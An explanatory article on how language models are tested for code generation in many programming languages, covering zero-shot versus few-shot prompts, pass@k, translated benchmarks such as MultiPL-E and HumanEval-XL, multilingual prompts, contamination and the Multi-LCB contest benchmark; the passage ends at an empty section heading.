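# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting of language models for code generation and translation across programming languages

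## How a frozen model is tested in many programming languages

Large language models learn to predict text that includes a great deal of source code, so they can write programs in Python, Java, Rust and dozens of other languages. Researchers compare how well a model writes code in different languages by giving it the same kinds of task in each one, running its programs and counting how many work. They also test code translation, in which the model is given a working program in one language (the source language) and rewrites it in another (the target language). Models score high in Python and Java, but their scores are less even in languages such as Racket, Haskell and Scala. In languages that rarely appear in their training text, most of the programs they write do not run.

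Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and researchers then call the model frozen. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a deployed model therefore does not learn in the ordinary machine-learning sense while it generates text. A tester can still change the prompt, the text given to the model. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which continues the training on examples of the task, often thousands, and so produces a different model. The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls prompting the most lightweight method available and adds that the original training data limits what it can achieve.

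### Prompts with and without solved examples

The terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot come from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction in plain language with no demonstrations. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100 at the time. The model's weights stay fixed in all three cases. Studies of code can use fewer demonstrations. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) put five solved tasks in each few-shot prompt. Prompts with a hundred or more demonstrations are usually called many-shot.

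Suppose the task is a function that averages the positive numbers in a list and returns `None`, meaning "no value", when the list has no positive numbers. For Rust, a language that programmers often choose for fast system software, a zero-shot prompt might read:

```
Complete this Rust function. It returns the mean of the positive
numbers in a list, or None if there are none.

fn mean_positive(numbers: Vec<isize>) -> Option<f64> {
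```

The last line is the function's signature: its name, its inputs and, in Rust, the type of its result. A few-shot prompt for the same function puts solved tasks in front:

```
Return half of n, or None if n is odd.
fn half_if_even(n: isize) -> Option<isize> {
    if n % 2 == 0 { Some(n / 2) } else { None }
}

Return half of n as a decimal number.
fn half(n: isize) -> f64 {
    n as f64 / 2.0
}

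Return the mean of the positive numbers in a list, or None if
there are none.
fn mean_positive(numbers: Vec<isize>) -> Option<f64> {
```

Although the solved tasks don't involve averages, they show two pieces of Rust syntax that a correct answer needs: `Some` and `None` for a result that may be missing, and `as f64` for converting a whole number to a decimal.

The first prompt would still be zero-shot with an added line such as `mean_positive([2, -1, 4]) == 3.0`, because the line gives a result without the code that produces it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that much later work builds on. Each HumanEval prompt has a signature and a short description, and most also list a few inputs with the expected outputs. Researchers still count these prompts as zero-shot.

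### What a strictly typed language demands

A correct Python answer to the sample task is short:

```python
def mean_positive(numbers):
    chosen = [n for n in numbers if n > 0]
    if not chosen:
        return None
    return sum(chosen) / len(chosen)
```

The Rust version follows the same steps:

```rust
fn mean_positive(numbers: Vec<isize>) -> Option<f64> {
    let chosen: Vec<isize> =
        numbers.into_iter().filter(|n| *n > 0).collect();
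    if chosen.is_empty() {
        return None;
    }
    let total: isize = chosen.iter().sum();
    Some(total as f64 / chosen.len() as f64)
}
```

Rust has strict typing. Before any code runs, its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code whose data types do not fit together. The function's signature must declare that the input is a list of whole numbers (`Vec<isize>`) and that the result is a decimal number that may be absent (`Option<f64>`). In Python, such declarations are optional. Python also returns a decimal when it divides one whole number by another, while in Rust the programmer must convert both the total and the length before dividing. The Python function returns a number in one case and `None` in the other, and nothing forces the caller to check which. In Rust, the code does not compile unless the number is wrapped in `Some(...)`.

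These differences also make the tests harder to create. In *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) translated HumanEval and a second set of Python problems, MBPP, into 18 other languages. For each language they wrote a translator program of about 200 lines that converts signatures and tests and leaves the function body for the model to write. For Rust they mapped Python's whole numbers to `isize`, its decimals to `f64` and its optional values to `Option`, as in the code above. Five HumanEval problems use types such as Python's `Any`, which accepts a value of any kind, and the translators could not express these in most of the traditional strictly typed languages.

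Some HumanEval problems rely on types that a target language may not support, and whether to keep them is a judgement call that changes the test. Cangjie, a strictly typed language that appeared in 2024, is the native language for HarmonyOS apps. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) leaves nine problems that rely on `Any` out of its Cangjie version of HumanEval, on the grounds that Cangjie's type system does not support it, and keeps the other 155. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) translates all 164 by using an `Any` interface that Cangjie does have and adding explicit conversions where the tests need them. Two scores on "HumanEval in Cangjie" can therefore refer to different sets of problems.

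### Pass@k and compile rate

Chen and colleagues scored generated code by running each program against unit tests, which are fixed inputs with known correct outputs. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, and pass@1 is the share of tasks on which the model's first program does so. Early studies had scored code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues argued against this because very different programs can do the same job.

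Models usually choose their output partly at random, so a second attempt at a task can succeed where the first failed. Pass@k extends the measure to k attempts: it is the probability that at least one of k programs passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it for each problem from a larger number of samples n, of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all among the n−c wrong ones.

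If a model writes five programs for a problem and two are correct, then n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the share of correct programs. For k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only wrong programs, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. If all five programs for a second problem are wrong, its pass@2 is 0, and the average over the two problems is 0.35.

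Estimating pass@2 directly from the estimated pass@1, here 0.4, gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. It is too low in this example because the formula assumes drawing with replacement, so it counts cases in which the same wrong program is drawn twice.

The choice of k in pass@k greatly affects the score. On HumanEval, Codex, the OpenAI code model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Reaching the second figure in practice requires tests to pick out the working program. Pass@1 is closer to the experience of a user who asks once and takes the answer.

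Studies also differ in how many programs per problem they use to estimate pass@1. Cassano and colleagues generated 200 and found that the estimate stabilizes after about 20. They measured 15.5% for the model InCoder on the Python version of MBPP, while its developers had reported 19.4% from a single program per problem. Cassano and colleagues suspected that the single sample had inflated the older figure, but this is doubtful because one sample has the same expected value as the average of 200. It is only noisier, with a standard error of at most two percentage points on a set of some 400 problems. Chance could account for part of the gap, and so could the prompts, since InCoder's developers had left out the function signature that Cassano and colleagues supplied.

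Compile rate is the share of generated programs that the target language's compiler accepts, whether or not they pass the tests. Cheng and colleagues report it next to pass@1 because the difference between the two isolates logic errors. If a model writes the Rust function above but forgets `as f64`, the program does not compile, which lowers both scores. If it writes `*n >= 0` instead of `*n > 0`, the program compiles but fails on the list [0, 4], returning 2 instead of 4, which lowers only pass@1. In Python, many type errors appear only when the program runs, so compile rate is mainly useful for strictly typed languages.

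### Resource level

Resource level means how much code in a language was available for training. Model developers rarely publish the exact amounts, so researchers estimate them, usually from public repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Giagnorio and colleagues counted these on 2 July 2025 and sorted nine languages into three levels, following earlier studies for the upper two:

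| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Level |
|---|---|---|
| MoonBit | 400 | no-resource |
| Gleam | 2,900 | no-resource |
| Racket | 22,200 | low-resource |
| Julia | 81,000 | low-resource |
| Haskell | 155,000 | low-resource |
| Lua | 517,000 | low-resource |
| R | 981,000 | low-resource |
| Java | 18,700,000 | high-resource |
| Python | 21,500,000 | high-resource |

The levels are not evenly spaced. Racket has less than eight times as many repositories as Gleam but is one level above it, while R has 44 times as many as Racket and is on the same level. Cassano and colleagues drew the lines differently, combining GitHub activity with the TIOBE popularity index to sort languages into four classes, with Lua in the lowest and R one class above.

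Counts like these are only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. The latest training cutoff that Giagnorio and colleagues could establish for their models was March 2024, and before that month GitHub held only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit ones, far fewer than in the table. Repositories also vary in size. When the researchers gathered recent code in the two languages, they used about eight times as many Gleam repositories as MoonBit ones (2,159 against 262) but collected only about twice as many tokens (28.2 million against 13.1 million). A token is a word or part of a word that a model processes as one unit.

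Developers then select training data from the code that exists. CodeGen's developers, for instance, gave it extra training on six languages. Selection can even reverse the ranking of two languages. R has almost twice as many repositories as Lua, but among repositories with about ten stars or more (a star is a user's mark of interest), Lua is slightly ahead, with 19,000 to R's 18,000. Repository counts also leave out tutorials, documentation and question-and-answer sites, which are used in training too.

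No count measures what a model can carry over from a similar language, either. Giagnorio and colleagues compared four models on three benchmarks, and Lua scored above R in eleven of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark. They suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python. The star counts could also explain the gap, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The broad levels are more reliable than the ranking within them, since the same models scored between 0 and about 20% in Gleam and MoonBit.

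### What "zero-shot" leaves open

Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "zero-shot" was ambiguous because some researchers used it for any test without weight updates, even when the prompt contained demonstrations. Code studies that follow Brown and colleagues' definition include no solved examples in zero-shot prompts, but the rest of the prompt still varies.

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tests models on programming-contest problems in twelve languages. Its prompt gives the language, the problem and sample inputs and outputs, but no signature, and the model has to write a complete program that reads its input as text. For the averaging task in Rust, the model would have to split a line of text into numbers, choose the types itself and print the answer in the required form, so it could fail for reasons that have little to do with averaging. The original MBPP prompts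 included the tests that would later judge the program. Cassano and colleagues removed these tests and supplied a signature. Cheng and colleagues ran their models twice, once with only the task and once with a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's grammar before it. Both versions are zero-shot because neither adds solved tasks, and a prompt with the language's entire documentation would be zero-shot too.

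| Study | Given besides the task description | Programs per task behind pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | signature, usually sample results | 200 |
| Cassano and colleagues | signature in the target language; sample results for most HumanEval problems | 200 |
| Giagnorio and colleagues | signature in the target language | 10 |
| Ivanova and colleagues | sample inputs and outputs, no signature | 10 |
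| Cheng and colleagues, plain prompt | any code in the task text, rewritten in Cangjie | 1 |
| Cheng and colleagues, grammar prompt | the same, plus the grammar summary | 1 |

Even small additions to a prompt can change the score. Perl functions traditionally receive their inputs as one unnamed list, and the prompts of Cassano and colleagues included lines that named each input. Removing those lines lowered Codex's pass@1 in Perl by 8 percentage points. Two studies could therefore report "zero-shot" scores that far apart for the same model and language because of a few lines in the prompt.

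## Benchmarks that pose the same problems in many languages

A parallel benchmark poses the same problems in several programming languages so that researchers can compare a model's ability across them. Writing one by hand is slow because HumanEval's 164 problems in 19 languages, for example, would need more than 3,000 prompts, each with its own tests. For MultiPL-E, Cassano and colleagues automated the work by writing a short program for each added language to translate the problems from Python.

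### How MultiPL-E translates a problem

In problem 136 of HumanEval, the model has to find the largest negative and the smallest positive whole number in a list. With a shortened description, the Python prompt looks like this:

```python
def largest_smallest_integers(
        lst: List[int]) -> Tuple[Optional[int], Optional[int]]:
    """Find the largest negative and the smallest positive
    integer in a list. Use None for one that is missing.
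    >>> largest_smallest_integers([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7])
    (None, 1)
    """
```

The rules that Cassano and colleagues list for Rust turn it into this:

```rust
/// Find the largest negative and the smallest positive
/// integer in a vector. Use None for one that is missing.
/// >>> largest_smallest_integers(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7])
/// (None, Some(1))
fn largest_smallest_integers(
    lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>) {
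```

Some HumanEval problems, including this one, have no type annotations in the original. Cassano and colleagues added them to the Python version so that the translator could map them to Rust types. MBPP has no annotations, so the translator infers its types from the values in the tests.

The types also determine how the translator writes each value. The expected result `(None, 1)` becomes `(None, Some(1))` because the signature marks both numbers as optional. The translator converts values the same way in the prompt's sample results and in the hidden tests.

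Simple rules replace Python's vocabulary in the description. Here "list" becomes "vector". In Perl, "dictionary" becomes "hash", and `True` and `False` become 1 and the empty string, because Perl has no separate Boolean type. Cassano and colleagues left "integer" alone because it also has a mathematical meaning. They kept Python's `>>>` marker for sample results in every language because many languages have no equivalent.

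The last step is the comparison in each test. Python's `==` checks two lists element by element, while JavaScript's `==` checks only whether two arrays are the same object. The JavaScript tests therefore import a comparison function from a testing library.

Some languages required less natural choices. Java has no built-in tuples (fixed groups of values, like the pair in the example), so the Java version uses an outside library. Bash functions have no named parameters, and Bash programs usually pass lists as space-separated text, so the Bash prompt describes this encoding in a comment. R's lists look more like Python's lists than its vectors do, but R programmers mostly use vectors, so the translator produces a vector whenever all the items have the same type.

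Cassano and colleagues removed three of the 164 problems because their prompts contain Python helper functions, and they replaced random tests with fixed ones in two others. The remaining 161 problems in 19 languages would make 3,059 prompts, but some are lost in strictly typed languages that cannot express types such as `Any`. The rules for Go also exclude optional types, so the example above would have no Go version. MBPP adds 401 problems per language. Cassano and colleagues left out C and SQL because too many Python data types have no natural counterpart there.

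### Early scores

Cassano and colleagues tested three models in 2022. The strongest, a newer version of Codex than the one in the original HumanEval paper, solved 45.9% of the Python problems on the first attempt, against 28.8% for the older version. It scored 2.3 percentage points higher in JavaScript than in Python, a difference that chance could explain. Its scores in C++, Scala and TypeScript were also statistically indistinguishable from its Python score. It passed 40% in Java, PHP, Ruby, Rust and Lua, and was weakest in Racket, R, D and Bash.

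CodeGen reached 19.2% in Python. It did best in the languages its developers had given it extra training in, and almost as well in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types added. InCoder was the weakest of the three models. It scored highest in Python on HumanEval, but on MBPP it scored higher in JavaScript, TypeScript and PHP than in Python, even though the MBPP problems were originally written for Python.

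A year later, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, used MultiPL-E to test two models from BigCode, an open research collaboration. They trained StarCoderBase on code in 86 languages from The Stack, a public collection, then trained it on another 35 billion tokens of Python to make StarCoder. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval for ten of the 19 languages. It includes code-cushman-001, the OpenAI model that first powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

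| Language | CodeGen | code-cushman-001 | StarCoderBase | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 20.1% | 31.3% | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| JavaScript | 19.2% | 31.3% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Python | 19.3% | 30.7% | 30.4% | 33.6% |
| Scala | 2.4% | 27.6% | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| Lua | 8.5% | 26.2% | 26.6% | 23.9% |
| C# | 8.2% | 22.1% | 20.6% | 21.0% |
| Ruby | 0.0% | 28.6% | 17.3% | 1.2% |
| Swift | 1.3% | 22.1% | 16.7% | 22.7% |
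| Racket | 0.7% | 7.1% | 11.8% | 0.1% |
| R | 6.5% | 11.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |

The last two columns show how extra training in one language, Python, affected the others. StarCoder gained three points in Python and five or six in Swift and R, but it lost nearly all of its ability in Ruby and Racket. Li and colleagues describe it as still competitive in most languages and speculate about why some improved.

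### What explains the gaps

The amount of training data may explain some of the differences between languages. Cassano and colleagues divided languages into four classes (high, medium, low and niche frequency) and estimated the odds of a correct program in each (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Their estimates imply that Codex's odds in medium-frequency languages were about 0.43 times those in high-frequency ones, and just under 0.2 times in both low-frequency and niche languages. Frequency therefore matters, but the niche languages did no worse than the low-frequency ones. Lua was Codex's ninth-best language although it accounted for only 0.2% of GitHub activity.

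The StarCoder study is better evidence than GitHub counts because Li and colleagues knew how much code in each language they had used for training. They fitted a straight line between pass@1 and the logarithm of that amount. For the finished model, the line accounted for about half of the variation between languages (R² = 0.51).

Scores can differ widely between languages with similar amounts of training data. StarCoderBase was trained on 48.9 GB of C++ and 44.7 GB of C#, yet it scored 30.6% in C++ and 20.6% in C#. Swift was left out of the selected languages by mistake, but the model still solved 16.7% of the Swift problems. Li and colleagues attribute results like this to the transfer of skills learned in one language to another. The model may also have seen some Swift in Markdown files and GitHub issues, which made up about 17% of its training tokens.

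Over the last fifth of the training run, scores improved only in languages with at least roughly 1 GB of training data, and the score in R fell. When Li and colleagues read the R programs from several stages of training, they found small mistakes, such as a missed edge case. Success on individual problems rose and fell without a pattern. A low score in a language with little training data can thus depend partly on when the developers stop training.

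Strict typing is another possible cause. It might help a model by narrowing its choices, or hurt by adding ways to fail. Cassano and colleagues found no significant overall effect on Codex (p = 0.33 on HumanEval), but their test had little power because it covered only 19 languages. Their results are compatible with odds of success in typed languages from a third to about one and a half times those in untyped languages.

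Their experiments within a single language are more informative:

- They replaced every type in the TypeScript signatures with `Any`, which removes the information that types carry. Codex's pass@1 fell by 2.5 points.
- They ran Codex's TypeScript programs without checking types first. The score did not change significantly, so the type checker had mostly rejected programs that would have failed anyway.
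- They removed the optional type annotations from the Python prompts. This made no significant difference.

Cassano and colleagues conclude that types do not guide the model's search in general. They suggest that types help where programmers normally write them, because a prompt with precise types looks more like good code in the training data.

The prompt accounts for some of the differences. Codex scored significantly lower when Cassano and colleagues deleted the sample results from the prompts. Replacing Python terms in the prompts helped slightly. Switching from single-line to multi-line comments raised the score in Racket by 1.9 points and lowered it in PHP by 3.1.

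The kinds of error also differed between languages. Cassano and colleagues classified Codex's failures in four of them. Programs that ran but gave a wrong answer made up about 65% of the recorded errors in Python, 46% in Swift and 35% in Racket. The other Racket errors often occurred because Codex wrote code that was not valid Racket. It used the keyword `return`, which exists in Python but not in Racket, left brackets unmatched about 2,000 times, and sometimes switched to Markdown. The researchers suspect it switched because the first line of a Racket file, `#lang racket`, resembles a Markdown heading. Codex therefore seems to have had more trouble with the language itself in Racket than in Python.

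### Problems that began in Python

Cassano and colleagues say the main weakness of their design is that HumanEval and MBPP consist of basic exercises and simple interview questions, while programmers use Bash, Rust and R for very different work. For example, a Bash programmer would rarely write a function on nested lists, and a benchmark translated from Python contains no shell pipelines.

Data types add a subtler bias. Codex did far worse on tuple problems in Java than in Python. Java has no built-in tuples, so the translator chose an outside library for them, and the Java score partly measures knowledge of that library. Codex handled tuple problems well in JavaScript, which also lacks tuples, because the translator turned them into ordinary arrays. Across all languages, however, Cassano and colleagues found that a problem's data types had no significant effect on performance.

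A model's score in a language can depend as much on how the benchmark was translated as on the language itself. Amazon researchers built a separate translation of HumanEval, which Cassano and colleagues criticized for using vague types such as `Any` in Scala and Java where more precise ones exist. Codex and StarCoderBase did almost as well in Scala as in Python on MultiPL-E. On HumanEval-XL, which builds on Amazon's translation, Scala was one of two languages in which every tested model struggled. The two studies tested different models, so the translation may not be the whole reason for the difference, but neither benchmark alone is enough to conclude that Scala is hard for language models.

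For *McEval* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ten software developers wrote problems, solutions and tests for 40 languages, including AWK, Emacs Lisp and Visual Basic, instead of translating existing problems. At least two annotators handled each sample, and three volunteers then checked the set and corrected errors. *McEval* has 2,007 code-generation tasks, about 50 per language, and related tasks in which a model explains code or fills in missing lines. It is not fully independent of HumanEval, because the paper's example of code explanation, a Rust function that separates groups of parentheses, solves HumanEval's second problem.

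A drawback of this design is that each language has its own tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, solved 90% of the Haskell tasks, 76% of the Python tasks and 58% of the C++ tasks. With 50 tasks per language, the standard error of each score is four to seven points, so chance cannot explain the 32-point gap between Haskell and C++. More plausibly, the C++ tasks were harder. Chai and colleagues nevertheless group the scores by type of language and report that models do worse in functional languages such as Haskell, a comparison that isn't valid when the tasks differ between languages.

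Scores of different models within one language are comparable, because the tasks are then the same. They show where progress between two models was largest:

| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 50% | 90% | +40 |
| Emacs Lisp | 26% | 64% | +38 |
| Racket | 40% | 66% | +26 |
| Python | 60% | 76% | +16 |
| JavaScript | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| C++ | 58% | 58% | 0 |
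| Scala | 68% | 32% | −36 |

Outside Scala, the newer model, GPT-4o, improved most in the smaller languages and hardly at all in JavaScript and C++. Its fall in Scala looks like an artifact. GPT-4 Turbo, which is close to GPT-4o in most languages, scored 66% there, and a model that improved so much in Haskell is unlikely to have lost half its ability in Scala. A systematic problem in how GPT-4o formats its answers, such as a missing wrapper around the function, could produce such a drop. Chai and colleagues do not discuss the drop.

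### Instructions in other human languages

All of these tests describe their tasks in English. Many programmers work from specifications in another language, and a model trained on far less Hindi than English might misinterpret a task described in Hindi.

*HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) varies both the human language and the programming language. The researchers started from Amazon's HumanEval translations in 12 programming languages and used GPT-4 to translate the problem descriptions into 23 human languages. They then had GPT-4 translate each version back into English and compared the result with the original using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. If the score was 0.95 or lower, they repeated the translation up to three times and discarded the problem if it still failed. They also checked a random sample by hand. Eighty problems remained, each available in every combination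 of the 12 programming languages and 23 human languages, for a total of 22,080 prompts.

For Python, Peng and colleagues sorted the human languages into three groups by how much text and data exist in them. GPT-4's average pass@1 was almost the same in each:

| Human languages | CodeGen2 (16B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-resourced (such as English, Chinese, Arabic) | 20.8% | 62.5% | 78.5% |
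| Middle group (such as Russian, Italian, Persian) | 19.1% | 66.4% | 78.8% |
| Least-resourced (such as Greek, Hebrew, Tagalog) | 19.6% | 60.4% | 77.6% |

Scores differed more between individual prompt languages. GPT-4 scored 81.3% with Vietnamese prompts and 71.3% with Greek ones, a gap of eight problems out of 80. Peng and colleagues conclude that models struggle to extract the same meaning from different languages. The evidence suggests that prompt language has a modest effect on GPT-4's scores.

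The design probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. The filter kept only descriptions that survive translation into all the languages, and these are likely to be the simplest ones. GPT-4 was both the translator and one of the models under test, so it received prompts in its own wording. Even the least-resourced group contains languages with millions of speakers and a considerable amount of digital text. *mHumanEval* (Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri, 2024) extends the range to more than 200 human languages, with prompts that are mostly machine-translated and checked for quality, and includes expert human translations for 15.

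One result of HumanEval-XL is suspect. GPT-3.5 solved over 60% of the problems in Python but scored below CodeGen2, a much weaker model, in each of the other 11 programming languages. Peng and colleagues attribute this to CodeGen2's specialized training on code. But on McEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 60% of the tasks in Python, 72% in Java and 62% in Kotlin. The more likely cause is the test set-up. For example, the chat model may have restated the function when the tests expected only its body.

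Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, took 230 Python and 230 Java tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real open-source projects, and translated the descriptions into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4 drafted the translations, and native speakers on the team corrected every prompt. They restored English terms that GPT-4 had translated unnecessarily, such as the Python term "decorator", which had become "decoratore" in Italian. The function signatures stayed in English so that the tests would still run.

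They then had three models write each function ten times, for a total of 69,000 programs. The table shows the share that passed the tests.

| Model and task | English | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Python | 23.4% | 30.0% | 22.4% | 24.1% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 26.9% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 24.1% | 25.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python | 25.1% | 31.0% | 25.3% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
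| GPT-4o mini, Java | 32.8% | 31.2% | 33.6% | 32.3% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Java | 26.4% | 26.8% | 25.7% | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Java | 37.1% | 32.3% | 17.9% | 35.0% | 37.3% |

English prompts had no consistent advantage. In Python, all three models did best with Chinese prompts, by three to seven points over English. The Chinese advantage did not carry over to Java or to a further test on 100 whole Python classes, where no difference between Chinese and English was significant. The design also cannot separate the effect of Chinese from that of careful human rewriting, which may have made terse descriptions clearer.

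Claude's score fell from 37.1% to 17.9% when the Java prompts changed from English to Hindi, the largest gap in the table. Its compile rate also fell, from 49.0% to 33.9%. The other two models showed no such drop, which suggests the weakness is specific to Claude and to Hindi prompts for Java.

Most of the smaller differences are less certain than they seem. Afrin and colleagues counted each of the ten runs as a separate observation in their significance tests. They ran the models at the setting with the least randomness, where repeated runs tend to give nearly the same program, so the effective sample is closer to 230 tasks than to 2,300. By their tests, DeepSeek's drop of less than one point from English to Hindi in Python is statistically significant, though it amounts to about two tasks.

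### Contamination and high scores

HumanEval has been public since 2021, so its problems and solutions may be in the training data of any later model. Cassano and colleagues acknowledged that Codex might have trained on the Python solutions. They argued that the effect of any leak must be negligible, because the 18 translated versions were new and Codex did as well in some of them as in Python.

A leak of Python solutions into the training data could raise a model's scores in both Python and JavaScript, which weakens the reply. A model that has memorized a Python solution can rewrite it in JavaScript, and the two languages are similar enough that this may be easier than solving the problem. The reply also applied only to models trained before Cassano and colleagues published the translations, since later models could have been trained on them.

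Model developers try to remove test problems from their training data. Chai and colleagues, for example, trained their own model after deleting examples that shared exact word sequences with HumanEval, MBPP, MultiPL-E or McEval. Such a filter misses solutions that use different variable names or are written in another programming language. Translated benchmarks are especially vulnerable to leaks from solutions in other languages.

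Chai and colleagues also compared the scores of open models on MultiPL-E and McEval. Many models scored much higher on MultiPL-E in Python, but their average scores across 11 languages were consistent between the two benchmarks. They attribute the Python gap to the simplicity of HumanEval's tasks. Memorized solutions would produce the same pattern, so the comparison does not distinguish the two explanations.

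High scores also make it harder to compare languages. In MultiPL-E's version of HumanEval, each problem accounts for about 0.6 percentage points of the score. If a model solves nearly all of them in both Python and Java, a few unusual problems or faulty tests determine which language scores higher, and the scores may not show a real difference in ability. GPT-4 already solved about 78% of HumanEval-XL's Python problems, and Afrin and colleagues chose CoderEval partly because they considered HumanEval too easy for current models.

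McEval left more room for improvement when it appeared. The best average across its 40 languages was GPT-4o's 65.2%. The open model DeepSeekCoder-V2 scored 64.6%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo's 63.4%, although Chai and colleagues describe a clear lead of closed models over open ones. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, so McEval probably leaves much less room today. Harder problems with a known publication date would answer both objections, and Ivanova and colleagues used such problems, taken from contests, in Multi-LCB.

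## Fresh contest problems in twelve languages

LiveCodeBench guards against contamination by collecting new problems from the contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recording when each one appeared. Testers can then limit scoring to problems released after a model's training data was gathered. LiveCodeBench tests only Python programs, but Multi-LCB (Ivanova et al., ICLR 2026) extends it to eleven more languages: C++, Java, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Rust, Ruby, PHP, Kotlin and Scala. Multi-LCB uses the same 1,055 problems in all twelve.

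### Turning function calls into text

AtCoder and Codeforces problems require a complete program that reads its input as text and prints an answer, so their tests work in any language. LeetCode problems are harder to reuse because they require a Python function, which the tests call directly. Ivanova and colleagues rewrote these tests as text. The items of a list go on one line, separated by spaces, and a table starts with a line giving its number of rows.

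In one LeetCode problem, the program gets a list of enemies' energies and the player's own energy, and has to find the most points the player can win. The first example reads:

```
enemyEnergies = [3, 2, 2], currentEnergy = 2
Output: 3
```

After the conversion, the program receives two lines of text and must print 3:

```
3 2 2
2
```

This one test works in every language, so Multi-LCB needs no translators like MultiPL-E's.

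The price is that the model also has to write the code that reads the input. In Python this takes two lines:

```python
energies = list(map(int, input().split()))
current = int(input())
```

The same step in Rust is longer and gives a model more chances to slip:

```rust
use std::io;

fn main() {
    let mut line = String::new();
    io::stdin().read_line(&mut line).unwrap();
    let energies: Vec<i64> = line
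        .split_whitespace().map(|x| x.parse().unwrap()).collect();
    line.clear();
    io::stdin().read_line(&mut line).unwrap();
    let current: i64 = line.trim().parse().unwrap();
    // the solution itself starts here
}
```

The type `i64`, a 64-bit integer, also matters because the problem allows 100,000 enemies with energies of up to a billion each. Their sum can reach 10¹⁴, while a signed 32-bit integer can hold at most about 2.1 billion. Python's integers have no size limit, but a Java program that keeps the sum in an `int` compiles and passes the examples, then prints wrong answers on the large hidden tests.

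Ivanova and colleagues used one zero-shot prompt for all twelve languages, changing only the language name in the opening instruction ("You are an expert Python programmer") and in the label on the answer block. Every program had six seconds per test and 4 GB of memory, whatever its language.

To check the conversion, they compared 17 of their Python scores with published ones for the same models and periods. The scores differed by about 3.6 points on average, and theirs was lower in 16 of the 17 cases. They attributed the differences to ordinary variation, but chance would rarely produce such a one-sided result. Something in their set-up, perhaps the conversion or the settings for running the models, probably makes the Python problems slightly harder. The effect is small next to most of the gaps between languages.

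### Scores on problems from February to May 2025

The main results cover 24 open-weight models, counting two OpenAI models twice because each ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The problems date from February to May 2025, and the spacing of the published scores implies that there are 131. The table gives pass@1, averaged over ten runs, for four models that write out their reasoning before answering.

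| Language | GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | Qwen3-235B Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 71.1% | 74.0% | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| C++ | 72.3% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 44.2% |
| Java | 70.4% | 73.9% | 67.8% | 40.8% |
| Kotlin | 71.0% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 17.3% |
| JavaScript | 70.5% | 67.0% | 64.6% | 10.8% |
| TypeScript | 70.3% | 62.5% | 58.9% | 10.5% |
| Rust | 70.5% | 47.7% | 63.1% | 2.8% |
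| Ruby | 70.2% | 49.4% | 62.4% | 18.3% |
| Go | 69.9% | 56.7% | 55.0% | 11.5% |
| PHP | 66.1% | 69.0% | 61.6% | 15.8% |
| C# | 57.3% | 66.5% | 61.6% | 29.9% |
| Scala | 54.1% | 57.6% | 62.3% | 6.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, scored between 69.9% and 72.3% in nine of the twelve languages. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking scored three points higher in Python but 23 points lower in Rust and 21 points lower in Ruby. The gap in Rust was even wider between Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, at 2.8%, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B, at 61.9%, even though they were almost level in Python, at 64.4% and 63.6%.

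There are only 131 problems, so a different selection could easily move a score by four points. That matters less when comparing languages, because every language has the same problems. The newest models in the study are from mid-2025, and Ivanova and colleagues tested no closed models, so the results do not show how large the gaps between languages are for the leading models of late 2026.

### Typed and untyped languages

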